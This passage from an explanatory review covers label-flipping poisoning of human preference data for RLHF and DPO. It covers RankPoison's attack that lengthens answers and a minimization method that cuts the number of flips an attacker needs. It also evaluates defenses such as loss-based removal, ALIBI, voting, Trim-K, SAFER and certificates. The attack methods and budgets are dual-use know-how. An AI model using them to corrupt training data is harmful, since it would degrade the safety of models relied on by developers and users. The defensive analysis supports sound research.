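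When RankPoison flipped 5% of the labels, LLaMA-7B gave a longer answer than its cleanly trained counterpart on 73.1% of prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. With random flips among the comparisons from the first step, answers were longer on 57.1% of prompts. RankPoison raised the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 9.9%, while random flips raised it to 13.7%. RankPoison failed when 1% of the labels were flipped and needed about 3% to work.

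RankPoison probably needs more flips than an attack that promotes a single response because every response has a length. Many unflipped comparisons therefore affect what the reward model learns about length, and the attacker has to outweigh them. To promote a single response, the attacker only has to outweigh the comparisons that involve it or similar responses.

*RLHFPoison* cautions that the attack reaches the policy only through the reward model, which makes it less effective, and that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a safer policy. In its experiments, the reward model's preference for length did not reliably predict the length of the policy's answers. The poisoned reward model preferred the longer response in 50.2% of test pairs, up from 41.5%, so it had no real preference for length, yet the policy wrote longer answers on nearly three-quarters of prompts. The reward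 model trained for one pass over the data favored long responses most strongly, but the policy trained with it gave shorter answers than the policies trained with the two-pass and three-pass reward models.

The LLaMA-7B results date from 2024, and Meta released that model in 2023. RankPoison did about as well on LLaMA-13B (73.7%). On OPT-6.7B it reached only 50.2%, but ordinary RLHF had also worked badly on that model. The newest model that Kusaka and colleagues attacked in November 2025 was Phi-3.5-mini, from 2024. These success rates may not hold for the much larger models of 2026.

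### Why large datasets can make attacks cheaper

The method that Kusaka and colleagues devised for making existing attacks cheaper amounts to a minimization problem. Let $\theta_O$ list the honest probabilities that the first response in each of the $N$ comparisons wins, and let $\theta_A$ list the probabilities after the original attack. The attacker looks for the cheapest change $\zeta$:

$$\min_\zeta \sum_{i=1}^{N}|\zeta_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Phi\zeta=\Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O),\quad -\theta_O\le\zeta\le 1-\theta_O.$$

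Each column of $\Phi$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in a comparison. The equation ensures that training ends at the same reward function, and the inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. If responses have $n$ features, there are $n$ equations for $N$ unknowns. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, many changes satisfy the equations, and some are likely to be smaller than those in the original attack.

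The four-comparison example in the previous section has one feature, so there is one equation for four unknowns. Rank-by-distance flipped P1 and P4, whose shifts add up to 8.5. The attacker can get the same total by flipping P2, which contributes 7, and changing the label of P4 by 0.23, which contributes the other 1.5. This reduces the total label change from 2 flips to 1.23. When only one person judges each pair, a label can't change by 0.23, so the attacker rounds that change down to zero and flips only P2. The trained $\theta$ is then about −0.05 instead of −0.10, and the target still ranks first.

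To test the method on language models, the researchers started from RankPoison with 5% of the labels flipped and trained the models with DPO. The last column shows the percentage by which the answers were longer than those of a cleanly trained model.

| Dataset | Model | Comparisons per feature ($N/n$) | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, before and after saving flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
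| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25%, 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29%, 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44%, 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163%, 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108%, 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55%, 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, with only 3,820 comparisons, the models had more features than training comparisons, and the method saved nothing.

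The reduction in flips on HH-RLHF is less impressive because the attack also became weaker. With Phi-3.5-mini, the attacker flipped 30% fewer labels but lost half of the effect. With Llama-2-13b, 20% fewer flips came with a 22% smaller effect. RankPoison might have done as well with fewer flips, so a fairer test would compare the two methods at the same number of flips. Even with the largest reduction, the attacker still has to flip about 5,600 labels instead of 8,040.

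Kusaka and colleagues also prove that adding features never lowers the minimum number of flips, provided that the features are fixed and the models with and without the extra features can both express the attacker's reward function. This proof doesn't cover the Amazon reviews, where the simpler linear model was harder to poison. A promotion attacker can use any function that ranks the target high, and a neural network can express more of these functions, including some that barely change the other scores. A neural network also adjusts its features during training, which greatly reduces the number of flips needed in the worst case that Kusaka and colleagues consider.

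## Which defenses were tested, and what has been proposed since

A developer who suspects poisoning can try to find and remove the flipped labels, or can train in a way that limits the effect of any one label. Wu and colleagues tested four existing methods, and none reliably stopped the attacks. Researchers had designed these methods for classification or regression, where labels are less subjective, and often to counter altered inputs. Wu and colleagues didn't test why the methods failed, so any explanation is an inference from how the methods work.

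### Removing suspicious comparisons

Spectral outlier removal comes from work on backdoor attacks, in which every poisoned input contains the same trigger. The trigger shifts the model's internal representations of those inputs in a common direction. The developer subtracts the average representation from each example's representation, finds the direction in which the data vary most, and removes the examples farthest out along it. To apply this to text comparisons, Wu and colleagues joined the winner's description and the loser's, in that order, into one list of numbers.

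A label flip only swaps the two halves of that list. Both outcomes are genuine, and neither contains a trigger. The flipped pairs all put an outcome like the target in the winner's half, but when only 0.3% of pairs are flipped, they are probably too few to determine the direction of greatest variation, which is more likely to reflect differences in subject matter.

Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained only on clean examples will predict poisoned ones badly. It looks for a split of the data where a model trained on one part has a high loss on the rest, and the developer keeps the first part. With preference data, a high loss is weak evidence of poisoning because honest people disagree, so even a model trained on entirely honest comparisons would mispredict many honest labels.

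Loss-based removal also treats a bad prediction as a sign of poisoning. The developer trains a model on all the data, removes the comparisons with the highest loss, and trains a new model on the rest. Wu and colleagues removed 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker had flipped, which gave the defense an advantage because a real developer would not know how many were flipped.

The method works only if the model has failed to learn the flipped labels. In the four-comparison example, suppose the rank-by-distance attack has flipped P1 and P4, so that $\theta\approx-0.10$. P2 now has the highest loss, although its label was not flipped and it is the only comparison still pushing the target down. A developer who removes the three comparisons with the highest loss would remove P2, P1 and P3 and train the new model on the flipped P4 alone, so the target would stay in first place.

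That example is extreme because half of its labels are poisoned, but Yang and colleagues found a similar effect at a larger scale. They tested a version of DPO that gives less weight to high-loss comparisons. When their greedy attack flipped 30% of the labels, the resulting policy diverged from the clean policy 3.7 times as much as it did under ordinary DPO. They suggest that once a model has fitted the flipped labels, the honest comparisons that contradict them have high loss.

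### Correcting for random noise

ALIBI, a method published in 2021 to keep labels private, adds random noise to every label before training. The noise limits how much any one label can affect the model, but ALIBI doesn't try to identify flipped labels. During training, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate each original label from the noisy label and the model's current prediction, and the model trains on that estimate.

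Suppose the noise reverses a quarter of labels, and the model gives $x$ a 90% chance of beating $y$. If the noisy label has $y$ winning, the estimated chance that the original label favored $x$ is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.25}{0.9\times0.25+0.1\times0.75}=75\%.$$

In ALIBI, the model's prediction mostly overrides the label. This helps against an isolated flipped label, because honest labels on similar comparisons lead the model to predict the opposite. It would help much less if the attacker had flipped most of the comparisons involving the target, since the prediction would then match the flipped labels. That may be why ALIBI failed on the safety data, where the same responses appear in many pairs.

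A simpler correction for noise shows how this kind of defense can backfire. If random errors reverse a share $\varepsilon$ of labels, the learner can replace the usual loss $\ell(z)$, where $z$ is the reward gap between the recorded winner and loser, with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

On average, this correction recovers the loss on clean labels. When Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of labels at random and set $\varepsilon=0.3$, it cut the policy's divergence by three-quarters, but under their targeted attack it made the divergence 3.7 times as large. The formula multiplies the gradient shift from every flip by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or 2.5 here. This makes up for the signal from correct labels that random flips cancel out, but it also strengthens a targeted attack.

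### Results in the four domains

Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it requires repeated training, which was impractical at that scale. In the other domains, they discuss only the remaining three defenses.

| Domain | Attack used in the test | Effect of the defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | Rank-by-distance, 0.3% budget | No significant effect |
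| MuJoCo | RBD-Norm | ALIBI helped considerably in Hopper and Walker2D but not in Reacher; the others usually did little |
| Atari | RBD-Norm | Limited effect; ALIBI was best, with loss-based removal usually close behind |
| Amazon reviews, linear model | Gradient-based, with the attacker's networks trained first | At a 10% budget, ALIBI cut success from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion; the others did little |

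The best defense result still left much of the damage in place. With ALIBI, the attack raised the lowest-ranked Amazon review above about 60% of the others, even on the linear model, which was the harder one to poison.

Some of the tests could have been harder for the defenses. RBD-Norm was not the strongest attack in Breakout, or in MuJoCo at larger budgets. The attacks also were not adapted to the defenses. An attacker who expected loss-based removal, for example, could choose label flips that the model would learn easily.

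### More annotators and more votes

Wu and colleagues suggest collecting data from many annotators who each label a small share. They also suggest having many people judge each pair and taking a majority vote. They tested neither measure.

With 700 annotators instead of 70, four malicious ones would supply about 0.6% of the labels instead of 5.7%, and would receive fewer of the comparisons near the target. But this assumes the number of malicious annotators doesn't grow with the pool. A developer who recruits hundreds of people online may not be able to screen them as carefully as the BeaverTails team screened its 70, and an attacker might register several accounts.

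Suppose a majority of five votes decides the label for each pair, and four of the 70 annotators are malicious. The four would hold a majority on about 0.17% of pairs if each vote came from an annotator drawn at random, or 0.07% if the five voters had to be different people. A single malicious vote could still decide the label whenever the other four votes split two against two.

If two honest annotators agree 61% of the time, as in BeaverTails, and every pair is equally contentious, four honest annotators would split evenly on about 23% of pairs. The four malicious annotators would decide the labels of about 7% of pairs in total, compared with 5.7% if each pair had only one annotator.

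Voting doesn't reduce the malicious annotators' reach in this case because every annotator now judges five times as many pairs. It does make the attack less reliable, because a lone malicious voter can't tell which votes will be decisive and would have to cast about four for every label they decide. Voting works much better when honest people agree. At 90% agreement, the four malicious annotators would control only about 0.8% of pairs. Voting offers little protection when people often disagree about which response is better.

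### Removing the comparisons with the most potential effect

In October 2026 Yang and colleagues proposed a defense designed for label flips. It uses the fact that, in log-linear DPO, flipping a comparison shifts the gradient by a fixed vector. The length of that vector gives each comparison a score,

$$s_i=\beta\,\big\lVert\psi(q_i,y_i^{\text{win}})-\psi(q_i,y_i^{\text{lose}})\big\rVert_2.$$

Swapping the winner and loser doesn't change a comparison's score, so a developer can calculate the score from poisoned data. Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest scores, flipped or not, and trains on the rest. The developer has to choose a $K$ at least as large as the number of flips.

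Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives less weight to the $K$ with the highest scores. Among these, the comparison with the $r$-th highest score gets the weight $e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}$, so a smaller $\tau$ brings the method closer to removing all $K$. In the main experiment, with $K=48{,}000$ and $\tau=20{,}000$, the highest-scoring comparison had a weight of about 0.09 and the lowest-scoring of the $K$ had a weight of almost 1.

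Removing comparisons can do damage even when nobody has flipped a label. In the four-comparison example, the scores of P1 to P4 are 2, 7, 4 and 6.5, leaving out the factor $\beta$. Trim-K with $K=2$ removes P2 and P4. Training on the remaining two gives $\theta\approx-0.21$, compared with $0.25$ on the full honest data, and this moves the target from last place to first.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the combined effect of trimming and the flips that survive it. Let $N$ be the number of comparisons, $s_{(j)}$ the $j$-th highest score, and $\delta$ the highest score that remains after trimming. For any set of up to $K$ flips, the gradient differs from that of DPO on the full clean data by at most

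$$\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K\delta}{N-K}.$$

The first fraction limits the effect of removing honest information, and the second limits the effect of the surviving flips. If training stays within a bounded region, this also limits how far the final policy can move.

The bound holds even for attackers who know the defense, but it doesn't prove that trimming helps. Without any defense, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$. The Trim-K bound includes that sum, so it is never lower than the bound for ordinary DPO. The exact effect of trimming may be smaller than the Trim-K bound, but calculating it requires the clean labels. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem does not rank defenses.

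The case for trimming therefore depends on experiments. The main one flipped 30% of the labels in data from Stanford Human Preferences. The table shows each policy's KL divergence from one trained on clean data, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Zero means the two policies match. The regularized versions add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the highest scores | Targeted greedy attack |
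|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Regularized DPO | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Regularized Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Regularized Soft-Trim-K | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, because those are the comparisons it removes. The remaining divergence of 0.018 comes from discarding 30% of the data, and Trim-K had the same divergence on clean data with the same $K$. The zeros in the no-attack column are for a developer who knows there is no attack and sets $K$ to 0.

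Against the targeted attack, Trim-K did worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the flipped comparisons, along with about 27,800 honest ones, and flipped labels still made up 25% of the remaining data. Regularization accounted for most of the improvement in the versions that succeeded, and adding Trim-K reduced the divergence by a further 9%. An existing method designed for changes in the user population did slightly better, with a divergence of 0.103, although it diverged by 0.096 even without an attack.

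The defense looks less useful at the budgets Wu and colleagues studied. Yang and colleagues repeated the targeted attack on smaller samples from three datasets. With 5% of labels flipped, regularized Trim-K at least doubled the divergence on each dataset compared with no defense. With 10% flipped, Trim-K without regularization was also worse than no defense on all three. The attack did little damage at these budgets, so the defense's side effects outweighed its benefits.

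None of these experiments tried to promote a single response. An attack that changed the answer to one prompt would barely affect an average over thousands of prompts. Trim-K would probably miss many of the flips in a rank-by-distance attack, because its score depends on how much the two outcomes in a pair differ, not on how close either is to the target. A developer who set $K$ to 90 to counter 90 flips in the safety data would remove the 90 pairs with the greatest differences, which might include few of the flipped pairs.

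The theory covers only log-linear policies. In a neural policy, the effect of a flip changes during training, so a score calculated at the start becomes outdated. In a preliminary test on a small network with 30% of labels flipped, regularized Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.213 to 0.115. Recalculating the scores every 500 training steps lowered it to 0.106. Without regularization, Trim-K again did worse than no defense.

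### Looking inside the reward model

Another way to choose comparisons is by what the model learns from them. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on a reward model. This is a network that breaks the model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of the features correspond to recognizable concepts, such as refusing to help with a crime. The researchers looked for features that differed most between winning and losing responses, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and kept 32. They then scored each comparison by how much more safety-related the winner's features were than the loser's.

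They first used these scores for an attack, flipping the comparisons that most strongly favored safe responses. They measured the effect with RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better response. For a model with about 1 billion parameters, flipping 0.5% of roughly 102,000 labels cut the safety score from 92.3 to 83.1. Random flips hardly changed it. Flipping 5% with the attack cut the safety score to 71.8 but left the score for ordinary chat about the same, so a developer who tested only ordinary chat would have missed the attack. The attack damaged safety judgments in general rather than the rank of one response.

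As a defense, Shi and colleagues removed the comparisons with the lowest scores. Removing 4% of comparisons raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and raised the score of a model about three times as large from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains are small, and flipping 0.5% of labels at random also happened to raise the smaller model's score, to 93.2.

The researchers tested removal only on the original data, not on data they had poisoned. It might work well against their own attack, because flipping a comparison reverses the sign of its score. The comparisons that most favored safety would then favor it least, so the developer would remove them first. But the developer would have to find the features using a reward model trained on the poisoned labels. Features related to safety would also be of little use against an attacker promoting a harmless response, such as one that recommends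 a particular product.

### Bounds that hold for any attacker

A defense that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a limit on the damage that any attacker could do within stated rules. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, derive certificates for a model that keeps learning as new data arrive. At each step, there is a fixed chance that the new example comes from an attacker who has watched all of the training so far. If $\theta$ stands for the current parameters, $\theta'$ for the parameters after the next update and $z$ for the attacker's example, the average damage in the long run is at most

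$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

Here $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$ measures the damage and $\lambda$ can be any function of the parameters. The changes in $\lambda$ from one step to the next average to zero over a long run, which leaves only the damage. A well-chosen $\lambda$ gives a lower limit, and the researchers search for one among quadratic functions.

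The certification method was tested on a linear reward model trained on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated by people for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The attacker could submit any example up to a certain size, including a genuine response with its rating reversed. Some combinations of learning rate and regularization gave much lower limits on the attacker's possible damage than others, so a developer could use the certificate to choose safer settings.

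The certificate from Bose and colleagues covers reversed ratings of single responses, but they did not test it on comparisons. The mathematics is similar for a linear reward model, since flipping a label reverses the sign of the difference between two outcomes' features. Extending the certificate to the Bradley-Terry loss would take further work, and they leave deep neural networks to future research. The certificate limits the average loss on a chosen set of examples rather than the rank of one outcome. To guard against promotion, a developer would have to guess which outcome an attacker might target and measure the damage on comparisons that involve it.
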